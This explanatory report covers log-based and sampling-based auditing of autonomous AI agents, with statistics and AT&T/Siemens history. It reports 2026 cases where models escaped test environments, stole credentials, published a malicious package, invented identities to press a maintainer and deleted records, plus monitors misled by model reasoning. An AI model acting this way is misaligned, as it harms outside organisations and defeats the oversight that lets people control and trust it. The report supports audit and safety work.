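# Continuous log-based auditing of autonomous software agents compared with sampling-based audit

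## What auditors look for in an agent's logs

An autonomous software agent is a program that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and move money. As an agent works, the software around it usually writes an action log, a time-ordered record of the tools the agent called, the inputs it gave them, the results that came back and any approvals it obtained. Some operators also keep the trace, which is the full record of one run, including the model's written reasoning if they store it. Some writers call this a transcript or a trajectory.

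Auditors use an agent's logs to establish what it did and whether it kept to its operator's rules, so the result of an audit depends on what the logs contain. Auditors can sample the records afterwards, as financial auditors have long done with invoices, or have software test every record as it arrives.

### One refund, field by field

In an invented example, an online shop has an agent that handles refund requests. The agent can pay the refund, refuse it or escalate the request to a person. It may pay up to £100 on its own; above that, the shop's policy requires a supervisor to approve the payment first. One entry in the action log might look like this.

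| Field | Entry | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 September 2026, 14:37:20 | Whether the approval came before the payment |
| Agent and model version | refund-agent 3.2, on the model version the shop adopted on 1 September | Whether behaviour changed after an update |
| Request | Customer wants £180 back on order 55102, a lamp that arrived broken | Whether the payment answers a real request |
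| Tool call | Issue refund: order 55102, £180, original card | What the agent did, for how much and to whom |
| Result | Payment processor accepted, reference 7731 | Whether the money moved |
| Permission used | Refunds up to £250, original card only | Whether the agent stayed within its access |
| Approval | Supervisor M. Osei, 14:36:55, order 55102, £180 | Whether someone approved this particular payment |

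Recent proposals for agent logs include much the same fields. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists the instruction behind a call, the permission in force, the tool's inputs and outputs, and the approval status. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds policy versions and overrides to the auditor's view. The refund entry lacks a policy version. If the shop had changed its £100 limit on 10 September, an auditor would need to know which limit applied four days later.

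Proposals differ on whether logs should include the agent's reasoning. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for an agent log, records the action that the model proposed and deliberately leaves out the model's raw reasoning. Nirupam Samanta, a security specialist writing for ISACA, an association of IT auditors, wants logs to capture the intent behind each decision, including the alternatives the agent rejected. The action is enough to check a rule like the £100 limit. Reasoning helps an investigator work out why the agent misread a request, but it cannot prove the cause, because a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its action.

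*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that leaving one required field out of a log's design can make a whole class of rules uncheckable, however many events the log holds. If the shop's log had no approval field, an auditor could not tell from a million entries whether supervisors approved the payments above £100. The paper calls this outcome "undecidable", a third verdict beside "comply" and "violate". It also distinguishes actions that appear in the record from actions an auditor can reconstruct. An auditor could not reconstruct a refund from a line that reads "refund issued" but gives no amount or card.

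Auditors also look at which system wrote each field. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a firm whose policy requires a person to approve certain external emails before its agent sends them. For one email, the agent's log lists a permission from a separate authorisation server, and the server's own log shows that a user approved it three seconds earlier. For another, the agent's log contains only a confirmation from its own chat interface, and the server's log has no matching permission. If the server's log is complete, the second email is enough to refute the firm's claim that every such email met the policy. Zhao constructed the case for teaching and ran no agent, but the same reasoning applies to the shop. The agent wrote the approval line in the refund entry, so an auditor would look for M. Osei's decision in a system that the agent cannot write to, and for payment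 7731 in the processor's books.

### Controls, gaps, drift and anomalies

A control is a rule or mechanism that should prevent or catch an unwanted action. The shop's controls are the £100 limit, the supervisor's approval, and a permission that covers only the customer's original card. In *Addressing Control Gaps in Agentic AI Governance*, Kale (2026) lists human approval of high-impact actions, logging and role-based access as typical controls in organisations that already use agents.

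A control gap is a place where a control is missing, does not work, or does not cover everything the agent can do. Suppose the shop's software applies the £100 limit to each payment but not to the order's total. The agent could then settle the £180 claim with two payments of £90, and both would pass. An auditor can find this gap by adding up all the payments on each order. A sample of single payments might include only one of the £90 refunds, which would look normal on its own. Samanta's article for ISACA gives a hypothetical example of a missing control, in which an agent assigned to improve system performance raises its own permissions for 30 minutes. The auditors later find a log entry for the change but no ticket or human approver, because nothing required a person to approve it.

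Drift is a change in an agent's behavior from an earlier baseline. If the refund agent paid 62% of requests in August and 74% in September, after the model update, each payment might still comply with the policy. Auditors can see the change only by comparing many entries. They also need to interpret it, because a faulty batch of lamps would raise the payment rate without any change in the agent.

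Anomaly detection automatically flags records that break a rule or depart from a baseline, such as an eleventh refund to the same customer in a month. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, defines a finding as the determination that a gap exists between the criteria and the actual condition of the activity under review. The IIA's *Continuous Auditing and Monitoring* (3rd edition, 2025) therefore calls anomalies "potential findings". Someone still has to review the eleven refunds and decide whether they indicate fraud or have a legitimate explanation, such as the customer buying for a hotel.

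### What an escalation record adds

Suppose a customer asks for a £900 refund on a sofa and the agent escalates the request. The action log records the time, the request, the call to the escalation tool and the result, "queued". The entry would be the same in very different cases. A supervisor may have read the request and refused it within the hour. The queue may belong to a team that the shop has disbanded. A trainee with no authority to approve a £900 refund may have approved it. A supervisor may have refused the request, and the agent may then have paid the £900 in smaller amounts.

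An escalation record shows when an alert or request was passed to a person, who received it, and what they decided. To be useful to an auditor, it must also state the recipient's authority at the time and link to whatever the agent did next. *Agent Flight Recorder* includes the approver's identity, the time and the prompt that the approver saw, and recommends a cryptographic signature or token that ties the person to the specific action. The prompt matters because a supervisor who saw "damaged item, refund?" approved something different from one who saw the figure of £900. Zhao concedes that no record can show what the approver understood.

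Nian and colleagues describe a case in which an auditor needs the sequence of events to judge an agent's action. An agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent changes the content and tries again, and a person approves the second attempt. If the log holds only the final email, an auditor cannot tell a clean action from a retry that got around the policy. Their survey of existing agent tools found that traces rarely mark retries, approvals and handoffs as distinct phases. A log without an escalation may mean that none happened or that nobody recorded it, a problem they leave open. Explicit markers at the start and end of each phase may help. Until logs have them, an auditor who finds no escalations for a month should check the supervisors' queue.

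### Who monitors and who audits

An organisation monitors its own systems, whereas an audit is done by someone independent of the people who run them. Both can use the same software, so they differ in who owns the work and who answers for it. The IIA assigns continuous monitoring to operational managers and to the risk and compliance staff who oversee them, and continuous auditing to the internal audit function. It warns that auditors who take over ownership of the monitoring may impair their independence. Under this division, a dashboard that the refunds team watches is monitoring, even if it tests every payment. Internal auditors can still rely on it to a degree. Under the IIA's guide, they cut duplicate tests where management monitors thoroughly, and check whether the monitoring is reliable.

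Four kinds of auditor examine agents in practice:

- internal auditors, whether employees, outside specialists working beside them, or a firm that supplies the whole function;
- outside audit and assurance firms, which examine a company's systems or claims under contract;
- evaluators, meaning research organisations and government institutes that test agents, often before release;
- regulators, who may have legal powers to demand records.

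Internal auditors have the best access but the least independence, since the company pays them. External auditors are more independent but usually work from records that the operator chose to keep. In Zhao's email case, the agent, the authorisation server and the mail gateway each write a separate log, which makes a false entry in one easier to catch. But the same firm holds and exports all three, so an external auditor who doubts the firm would want at least one record from elsewhere. For the refund agent, the payment processor could supply that record.

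Nian and colleagues define auditability as a system's ability to produce, preserve and expose enough trustworthy evidence for authorised parties to reconstruct and verify the agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and after it. None of these people can do their work without it. The agent's developer must build the logging, the company that deploys the agent must configure and protect it, and where several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating layer must keep their separate logs consistent.

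### Sampling and continuous auditing

Audit sampling means examining only some records to draw a conclusion about all of them. The US standard, PCAOB's *AS 2315*, and the international standard both define it roughly this way, and the international one adds that every item must have a chance of selection. If the shop's agent made 40,000 refunds in a year, an auditor might draw 200 at random, check each against the policy and the processor's records, and estimate the error rate for the whole year. The auditor can also legitimately test the 50 largest refunds, but the results support a conclusion only about those 50. Auditors use formulas to help set sample sizes, but they also rely heavily on judgement. *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, a study of seven firms' methods by the FRC, Britain's audit regulator, found that auditors documented those judgements poorly. Some teams had examined too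 few items to reach a conclusion because they overestimated the assurance they had from other work.

In the strict sense, continuous auditing means that software runs audit tests on every record when it is created or soon after. For the refund agent, the software would match each new entry to the processor's record and the supervisors' queue, test the limit per payment and per order, and send exceptions to an auditor. It would also monitor the controls, using the IIA's method of checking for changes from a baseline. If someone raised the £100 limit, the software would report the change, and the auditor would ask whether that person had the authority to make it.

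The strict sense requires audits to be continuous and to cover all records, but an audit can meet one requirement without the other. The IIA's guide suggests daily tests for duplicate invoices and monthly ones for purchase cards, and counts both as ongoing assessment. The IIA's guidance on how many records to test has also varied. In a version quoted in GRC Report's *The Idea of Continuous Assurance*, the IIA promised "ongoing audit testing of 100 percent of transactions", while the 2025 edition refers to "larger samples of transactions". The commentator in GRC Report objected to the promise, arguing that a test of every past transaction is still a test of the past, and of the data instead of the controls.

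| | All records | Some records |
|---|---|---|
| Soon after the action | Software tests every refund within a minute | A reviewer reads one refund in 50 as they come in |
| Months later | After a complaint, an analyst searches the whole year's refunds | An auditor draws 200 refunds at year end |

To catch the first pair of £90 payments in time to stop the second, a test must be both prompt and complete. A search of all refunds in December would find every pair, but long after the money had gone. A reviewer who reads one refund in 50 at random, on the day, would see both halves of a given pair about once in 2,500 times. Even a prompt and complete test would miss the pairs unless someone had written a rule about totals per order.

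### Questions for any audit of an agent

Whichever method an auditor uses, the same questions apply.

- What share of the agent's activity reached the log or the monitor? This is coverage, and a test of "all records" is only as good as this share. Zhao would check it by matching the log, in both directions, against a record that the agent does not write.
- How long did it take to discover an unwanted action? Delay costs more where nobody can reverse the action.
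- Which events did the method miss? The method cannot answer this about itself, so the auditor needs another source, such as customer complaints or test cases planted in advance.
- How many alarms were false? Nian and colleagues report on Aegis, a tool that checks an agent's calls before they run, which wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, an agent making 10,000 harmless calls a day would produce 120 false alarms daily.
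- What did it cost? Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, very little beside the seconds a model takes to respond. The larger expense is probably staff time, since the IIA warns of a high volume of flagged transactions in the early stages, along with investment that may run over several years.
- Who ran the test, who wrote the records, and could either of them have changed the result?
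- Could an outsider use the records later to establish what the agent did? In Zhao's case, one email stays undecidable because the firm lost an hour of the authorisation server's log while moving its storage.

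## Sampling compared with a full search: Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs

In July 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, searched the records of 141,006 test runs for cases where a model had reached the internet from a test environment that should have been sealed. It found six runs in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. An auditor using an ordinary sample size would have read about 60 of the 141,006 runs and almost certainly missed all six, even without making a mistake. Audit sampling estimates how often something goes wrong, and six in 141,006 is a very low rate.

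### How auditors draw a sample

The PCAOB, which oversees audits of companies listed in the United States, sets out much the same sampling procedure as the FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the British edition of the international standard. An auditor starts with the population, meaning all the records the conclusion will cover, and picks a sampling unit, which for an agent could be a run, a tool call or a day's activity. The auditor also needs evidence that the population is complete. In the PCAOB's example, a company has failed to record some of its purchases. An auditor can't find them by sampling the recorded purchases, and has to sample from a source where they would show up, such as later payments.

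The auditor then defines a deviation, the standards' term for an item in which a control did not work as prescribed. At the online shop with the refund agent, a deviation might be a payment above £100 that no supervisor approved. The tolerable rate is the highest share of deviations at which the auditor would still rely on the control as planned. The PCAOB suggests 5% or less where the auditor wants strong assurance from the sample alone, and 10% or more where other tests will support the sample. The auditor also sets an acceptable risk of passing a control that fails more often than the tolerable rate. The PCAOB mentions risks of 5% to 10%, which are equivalent to confidence levels of 95% to 90%.

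The auditor can give every item a chance of selection by using random numbers or by taking every hundredth item from a random starting point. Ideally, the auditor should draw the sample from the whole period under audit. If a selected item's record is missing and the auditor can't test the item another way, it normally counts as a deviation. This rule is probably fair, though it is harsh on operators with incomplete logs.

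The last step is to project the sample result onto the population. For a control, the deviation rate in the sample is the best estimate of the overall rate. For sums of money, the auditor scales up the misstatement found in the sample. In the PCAOB's example, a sample of 50 items from a population of 1,000 contains overstatements of $3,000, which projects to $60,000 for the population. The auditor also investigates the cause of each deviation. Under ISA 530, an auditor can treat a deviation as unrepresentative of the population only in extremely rare circumstances and after extra work to confirm that it is.

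### Where the figure of 59 comes from

Suppose that a control fails in a share p of all items. One item drawn at random is sound with probability 1 − p, and n items drawn from a large population are all sound with probability (1 − p)^n. The auditor wants a clean sample to be unlikely if the control is failing at the tolerable rate. At 95% confidence, "unlikely" means 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

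With a tolerable rate of 5%, n is −2.996 divided by −0.0513, or 58.4, so the auditor needs to test 59 items and find no deviations. Practitioners usually take the number from a table. Patron Accounting (2026) reproduces the tables in the sampling guide of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which give 59 for this case and 45 at 90% confidence. The PCAOB's example uses 60 items. If the auditor finds no deviations, the risk that the true rate exceeds 5% may be acceptably low, and if there are two or more, it may be too high. The example leaves a single deviation to the auditor's judgement.

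When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so n is about 3/p. It follows that if n items contain no failures, the failure rate is probably no higher than about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. This limit is 5% for 60 items, 1% for 300, and 0.1% for 3,000.

Neither formula includes the size of the population, which the PCAOB notes has virtually no effect on sample size unless the population is very small. An auditor who checks 59 items can therefore claim that probably fewer than 5% are bad, whether the population is 5,000 refunds or 141,006 test runs. That would still allow up to 250 bad refunds or about 7,050 bad test runs.

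An auditor checking invoices usually needs a limit on the error rate, because single errors are small and the concern is that they add up. That limit is much less useful where one failure is serious by itself. The PCAOB justifies sampling by weighing the cost and time of examining everything against the consequences of a wrong conclusion. Where that comparison does not justify accepting some uncertainty, it says "the only alternative is to examine all of the data".

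### The July search

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to start reviewing its own records two days later, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic selected the 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in which it thought a model could have obtained internet access. For speed, it used an AI agent to search, a method it calls agentic search.

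All the affected runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the tester hides secret information, the flag, on another machine in a made-up network, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Irregular, an outside company that builds and helps run such tests, had supplied the environments. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompts also set no limits on where a model could look for the flag.

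Anthropic reported three incidents:

- Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target in four separate runs, found a real company with the same name on the internet, and attacked that. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In each run its written reasoning eventually acknowledged that the company was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5, in a single run, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for software in the Python language. The package was available for less than an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company whose scanner installs new packages to check them. The model used credentials from that scanner to go further into the company's systems.
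- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets in a single run and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day the search began, and had identified the three incidents by the end of the next day. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

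Anthropic and Irregular had not known that the environments were open, and neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had detected the intrusion. PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically, but nobody traced the package back to the test. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler pointed out that in both the Anthropic and the OpenAI cases, the company that caused the harm also held the main evidence and looked at it only when something else prompted a review.

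According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic had previously monitored some high-risk evaluations, in a few cases as they ran, but had generally run automated reviews only on a sample of the transcripts afterwards. This sampling was in use during the months when the incidents happened, and it did not find them. Anthropic did not give the sample size. A random 1% sample of the runs would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample would have had a 47% chance. Even then, the automated review would have had to recognise the incident in the transcript.

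In the same post, Anthropic said it had paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, moved its riskier internal tests to stronger isolation, and added live monitoring that can end a run. It had also reviewed recent internal test transcripts with automated monitors and found several faulty configurations that models had used, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere. Outside testers who receive models with reduced safeguards must now commit to blocking the internet by default, verifying the block before every evaluation, and confirming that each challenge has a solution. They must also commit to writing limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as claims about the environment that may be false.

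### What a random sample would have found

Six affected runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A random sample of 59 runs has a 59 in 141,006 chance of including any particular run, so its chance of including at least one of the six is about six times that, or 0.25% (one in 400). An auditor who drew a fresh sample of 59 on each of 250 working days would still have been slightly more likely than not to see no affected run all year.

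To find the sample size that gives a 95% chance of including at least one, set (1 − n/141,006)^6 equal to 0.05. The answer is about 55,400 runs, or 39% of the total. (The formula for large populations gives 70,400, which is too many, because it ignores the fact that each run drawn leaves fewer to search.)

A sample that includes one affected run can still miss other incidents. Four of the six affected runs were part of one incident, at a single organisation, and the other two incidents involved one run each. A sample that covers a share f of the runs includes at least one run from each incident with probability f × f × (1 − (1 − f)^4).

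| Runs drawn at random | Share of all runs | Chance of at least one affected run | Chance of touching all three incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0.04% | 0.25% | practically zero |
| 3,000 | 2% | 12% | 0.004% |
| 14,100 | 10% | 47% | 0.3% |
| 55,400 | 39% | 95% | 13% |
| 137,400 | 97% | practically certain | 95% |

To be 95% sure of sampling all three incidents, an auditor would have had to read nearly all the runs, because two of the incidents occurred in only one run each and the sample would have to include both of those runs.

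The usual advantage of sampling, its lower cost, largely disappears here. If a person could check a run in ten minutes, 55,400 runs would take more than 9,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. Ten minutes is probably too low an estimate, since the Mythos 5 run alone contained 1,881 actions. No audit team would attempt this by hand, and any software cheap enough to read 55,400 runs could presumably read the remaining 85,600. Anthropic did not publish the cost of its search, but it found the three incidents in about a day.

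Anthropic also needed the review to identify the victims so that it could notify them. An auditor can use a sample to estimate roughly how many organisations might be affected, but cannot tell from that estimate which ones to notify.

### What the full search missed

The July search was incomplete. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, a post of 9 September, Anthropic (2026) disclosed a fourth incident. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it. It then got onto the internet and into a third party's machine, where it harvested credentials and read one person's personal information. This brought the total to four incidents and seven runs. The January incident happened three months before the earliest one reported in July.

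Anthropic's search had missed a set of transcripts from environments that also had internet access. It noticed them in August, while assembling records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The error seems to have been in the population Anthropic chose to search, which was the runs in which it believed a model could reach the internet. It was wrong about some environments. Auditors call this non-sampling risk, the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion for any reason other than having examined only a sample. The PCAOB warns that an auditor may test every transaction and still fail to detect a material error.

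In a letter of 2 September, the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not fully answered his questions about which models, dates and types of test the 141,006 runs covered, or about whether it could now confirm that the three incidents were the only ones. A week later, it was clear that Anthropic could not confirm this.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic reported finding the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity, which does not rule out less severe ones.

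This is much better evidence than the July search, but it has two weaknesses. Anthropic already knew about the four incidents when it designed the wider search, so finding them again is an easier test than finding cases planted without the searchers' knowledge. The result also depends on the first stage having correctly set aside some 472 million transcripts. Sampling those would give only limited assurance, because by the rule of three, a random sample of 3,000 that turned up no missed incidents could not rule out a miss rate of 0.1%, or about 470,000 transcripts.

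A reader can also have the right transcript and miss the problem. Anthropic tried one of its offline monitors, a model that reads transcripts after the event, on the records of the first three incidents. It flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 run and would probably have missed the incident. The agent had repeatedly described the environment as a simulation in its written reasoning, and the monitor treated it as one. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. By contrast, the monitor would have raised the alarm on the internal research model's run, but probably only because the agent had written down that it was causing harm. An auditor who has the full trace may therefore want to read it both with and without the reasoning.

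People also misread evidence. In July, Anthropic wrote that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models wrote. The September account of the Opus 4.7 incident also includes the deletion of records, which the July account did not mention.

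Most outsiders can check only part of Anthropic's account. Anthropic has published the transcript of the Mythos 5 run, but said in July that it could not yet release more because it had to protect the affected organisations. Casar objected that while Anthropic withholds the logs, nobody outside can test its assurance that its normal safeguards would have blocked these attacks. METR has wider access under an agreement, initially for eight weeks, that covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with it. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October that METR's researchers had received employee-level access to internal systems. Preparing for an outside reviewer had already led Anthropic to find the missing transcripts.

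### A population in which sampling would have worked

On 28 July, after Anthropic's discovery but before its announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a similar problem in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers one cybersecurity challenge that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet, and AISI counted 19 such actions across them. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project, then invented several online identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

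Ten runs in 122 is 8.2%, nearly two thousand times the rate in Anthropic's July count. A random sample of 30 would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten. The formula for large populations gives a sample size of 36, so this is one of the very small populations for which the PCAOB makes an exception. A reviewer could have read 30 of these transcripts in a week and discovered that something was badly wrong.

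The two rates are not directly comparable. AISI ran one difficult challenge and had deliberately given the agents internet access, whereas Anthropic's figure covers a large and mixed collection of tests. Anthropic also counted runs in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems, while AISI counted unsanctioned actions, including failed attempts. AISI's total would have been lower under Anthropic's definition. Such differences in definition are why the standards require an auditor to define a deviation before drawing the sample.

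AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic. The team running the evaluation began examining the agent's activity within minutes and ended every run within an hour of the alert. AISI then reviewed all 122 runs, rather than a sample, with automated scans and expert reading. A sample of 30 would have been enough to show that the problem existed, but each run would have had only a 25% chance of being included. Two of the 19 actions came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and an auditor who missed that run would have concluded that only Anthropic's model was at fault. AISI also had to find everyone the agents had approached so that it could contact them.

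### Choosing runs by risk

Auditing standards encourage more effective methods than a random draw from the whole population. Under the PCAOB's standard, the auditor should first examine every item for which no sampling risk is acceptable. The auditor can then divide the rest into groups with similar characteristics, called strata, and sample each one separately. If the groups are well chosen, the auditor needs fewer items for the same assurance. Under ISA 530, the results from each stratum apply only to that stratum.

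AISI's runs show how much stratifying can reduce the sample an auditor needs. Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the 122 runs and nine of the ten affected ones. An auditor who treated each model as a stratum would have needed to draw only 11 Mythos 5 runs for a 95% chance of including an affected one, compared with 31 runs drawn from all 122. Later evidence also supports grouping by model. In Anthropic's simulation of the July incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of its runs, while seven other Claude models did so in 12% to 39%. Nobody had those figures in July, so an auditor would have had to guess, reasonably, that the newest and most capable models needed the closest look.

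Stratifying by the supplier of the test environment would have been most useful in Anthropic's case, because all four incidents took place in environments that Irregular had built. Anthropic did not say how many of the 141,006 runs used those environments. If the number was 2,000, an auditor would have needed to review about 785 of them for a 95% chance of including at least one of the six affected runs from July. That is still 39% of the stratum, but a small team could review that many.

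An auditor could also use length to decide which runs to sample. ISA 530 describes value-weighted selection, in which every pound or dollar has an equal chance of selection, so larger items are selected more often. Test runs have no monetary value, but an auditor could weight them by the number of actions they contain. The seven affected runs each involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work. If they were ten times as long as the average run, a weighted sample of 59 would still have had only about a 2.5% chance of including one of the original six, ten times the chance with a plain random sample.

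The calculation for all three incidents also understates a real audit's chance of finding them. When deviations share a feature, such as a location or a type of transaction, ISA 530 lets the auditor identify and test every item in the population with that feature. An auditor who came across one of the Opus 4.7 runs would have asked how the model had reached the internet, traced the answer to the environment, and checked every other run in environments from the same supplier. The sample would then only have to find one affected run, so the relevant figure in the table is the 95% for 55,400 runs, not the 13%. This follow-up would also have helped with the fourth incident, provided the auditor asked Irregular for a list of environments instead of relying on Anthropic's view of which ones were online.

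All of these refinements depend on someone suspecting the right thing in advance. Anthropic also selected by risk in its July search. It examined all of the one stratum where it expected trouble, but the January incident was outside that stratum.

### Testing the network instead of reading the runs

Anthropic's incidents had a common cause in the network, which an auditor could have checked without reading any transcripts. The prompts stated that the environment had no internet access. An auditor can test this by starting the environment and trying to contact an outside server from inside it. If the connection succeeds, the isolation has failed for every run with that configuration.

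This changes the sampling unit from the run to the environment. Thousands of runs may share one configuration, so the auditor has far fewer items to test and can probably test them all. The fault is also much more common when counted by environment. Only seven runs ended in a break-in, but the opening presumably existed in many others whose agents never found it or had no use for it. Anthropic lists careful validation of all internet access paths among the measures that could have prevented the incidents, and its rule of checking before every evaluation is a test of the environment.

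A simple version of the test might still have wrongly indicated that the agent was contained. In the Opus 4.7 incident, the agent's own container had direct access to the internet, which one attempted connection would have revealed. Mythos 5 got out using credentials that it found during the task, so an auditor who tried to connect only from the machine where the agent started could have recorded a pass. The test has to cover every machine that the agent can reach and every credential that it might find. Anthropic now asks its partners to have the model under test try to escape under close human supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.

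The test also shows only whether the environments are sealed when it is run. An auditor who found them sealed in July would not know whether they had been open in April. To find out, the auditor would need the network logs, which should show connections to outside addresses regardless of what the agent wrote about them. Casar asked whether anyone had collected such logs and whose job it was to review them. He noted that Anthropic had not answered when he first raised the matter of unusual network traffic in August.

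An isolation test would not have helped AISI, because the connection was open on purpose. Having someone watch a record of network traffic did help. The unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July, so AISI caught them within about three days. Anthropic's search covered far more runs, but it found the April incident roughly three months after it happened and the January one more than six months after. By then the agents had taken the credentials, and the package had run on 15 machines. Checking every route out of the environment before the January run began could have prevented all four incidents.

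## Early continuous audits at AT&amp;T and Siemens

In the late 1980s, researchers at AT&T's Bell Laboratories built software to check a billing system every day, whereas Anthropic searched its records only after it had reason to suspect a problem. Miklos Vasarhelyi and F. B. Halper published an account of the AT&T system in 1991, and Alles, Tostes and colleagues (2006), in *Continuous auditing*, credit that account as the first proposal of its kind. Vasarhelyi (1996) discussed the system again in *The CPAS / CCM experiences* and was frank about its difficulties.

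### What the AT&T system read

AT&T's billing ran on mainframes. The researchers thought developing audit software on them would be too intrusive and too costly, so they worked from reports the billing system already produced for its users. An added instruction in the mainframe's job schedule sent a copy of each chosen report to a separate address. Another computer collected the copies every few minutes and mailed them to the auditors' workstation, where a small program extracted the figures and put them in a database. The workstation also kept the original reports, so an auditor could check any figure against its source.

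Vasarhelyi calls the direct measurements "metrics". For billing, they included the number of bills due to go out, the number held back because of a severe data error, and the total dollars billed. The software compared each metric with a standard and showed an on-screen alarm if the metric exceeded it.

The software also tested whether the metrics were consistent with each other. The dollars billed should equal the value of the invoices received, minus the value of those that failed a check, and minus any increase or plus any decrease in the value of invoices held over. If $5.0 million of invoices arrive, $0.2 million fail a check, and the value of held invoices grows by $0.3 million, the system should bill $4.5 million. If it bills only $4.1 million, someone needs to trace the missing $0.4 million.

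The thresholds had to allow for the day of the week and the season. Vasarhelyi doubted that most organisations had the data to set them well at the start, and expected them to learn by running the system. From experience, he recommended four levels of alarm:

- minor alarms about the auditing system itself;
- low-level alarms for the managers who run the operation;
- higher-level alarms that call in the auditor and start an "exception audit";
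- alarms that warn both the auditors and top management of a serious crisis.

An auditor could start from a flowchart of the whole billing system and open more detailed charts to find where a problem arose.

### From a tape of calls to a bill

Vasarhelyi explains the method with a fictitious system for billing long-distance calls. Other telephone companies send tapes of call records, which the system reads into datasets. It then splits the datasets into individual messages (the calls), prices them and prints the bills. If auditors know the usual ratio between one step and the next, they can predict the output from the input. He calls these links continuity equations.

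In his example, 2.3 tapes make one dataset, a dataset holds 130,000 messages, and the average message costs $0.71. A 25% discount applies to 47% of the customers. One tape should therefore produce:

130,000 / 2.3 × $0.71 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.47) ≈ $35,400

A delivery of 100 tapes should produce about $3.5 million in bills. But Vasarhelyi also supposes that the number of tapes per dataset varies between 1.8 and 2.8, so 100 tapes could produce between $2.9 million and $4.5 million, and an auditor relying on this ratio alone could miss the loss of ten tapes. He narrows the range by separating the suppliers, since independent companies send about 0.7 tapes per dataset and the Bell companies about 2.7. Counts that should match exactly, such as messages leaving one step and entering the next, allow a much tighter test.

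An auditor who counts only the number of failed records can also underestimate a problem. In Vasarhelyi's figures for an imaginary electricity company, 3 of the 355 usage records from Queens fail one check, which is less than 1%, but those three records contain 88 of the 828 units of electricity, or nearly 11%.

These tests used daily totals, so AT&T's system was continuous without testing every record. A wrong charge on one customer's bill would not have changed the totals enough to raise an alarm. Totals are still an easy way to check whether a log is complete. If the shop's refund agent logs 1,000 payments in a day and the payment processor settles 1,040, the auditor knows that 40 payments are missing from the log without reading any entries.

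### Turning auditors' knowledge into rules

Vasarhelyi found that collecting the rules was harder than building the software. The researchers interviewed auditors and read their working papers, but much of the knowledge was in manuals and system charts or known to the managers who used the system. Auditors were used to working from a few days of data, and some disliked the idea of a continuous audit. Those who tried it and saw the trends began to ask for more tests. The team did very little to validate the rules it had built in, Vasarhelyi admits, so a day without alarms was weak evidence that the billing was sound.

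Automation can also remove unwritten checks. When a company replaces a sales clerk with an electronic device, it also loses the clerk's supervisor and what Vasarhelyi calls the "sniff test", a person's ability to notice something odd without being told to look for it. Companies often automate one step, design controls for that step, and forget to review the controls around it.

One of Vasarhelyi's examples closely resembles the refund agent's two payments of £90. A manager with authority to spend $1,000 repeatedly splits larger purchases into parts below the limit. Each approval is valid on its own, so Vasarhelyi recommends keeping statistics on approvals over time and on how often people override the standard controls. He also expected software agents to become common in online systems, and thought they would make those systems riskier.

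### How the Siemens pilot tested controls

AT&T's software mostly followed the flow of bills and money. A later pilot at Siemens, the German engineering group, focused on controls. *Continuous Monitoring of Business Process Controls* (Alles, Brennan and colleagues, 2018; first published in 2006) describes the system that the researchers built for Siemens's internal IT audit department in the United States. The system ran separately from Siemens's enterprise system, the shared software for purchasing, payments and accounts, and could read data from it but not change anything in it.

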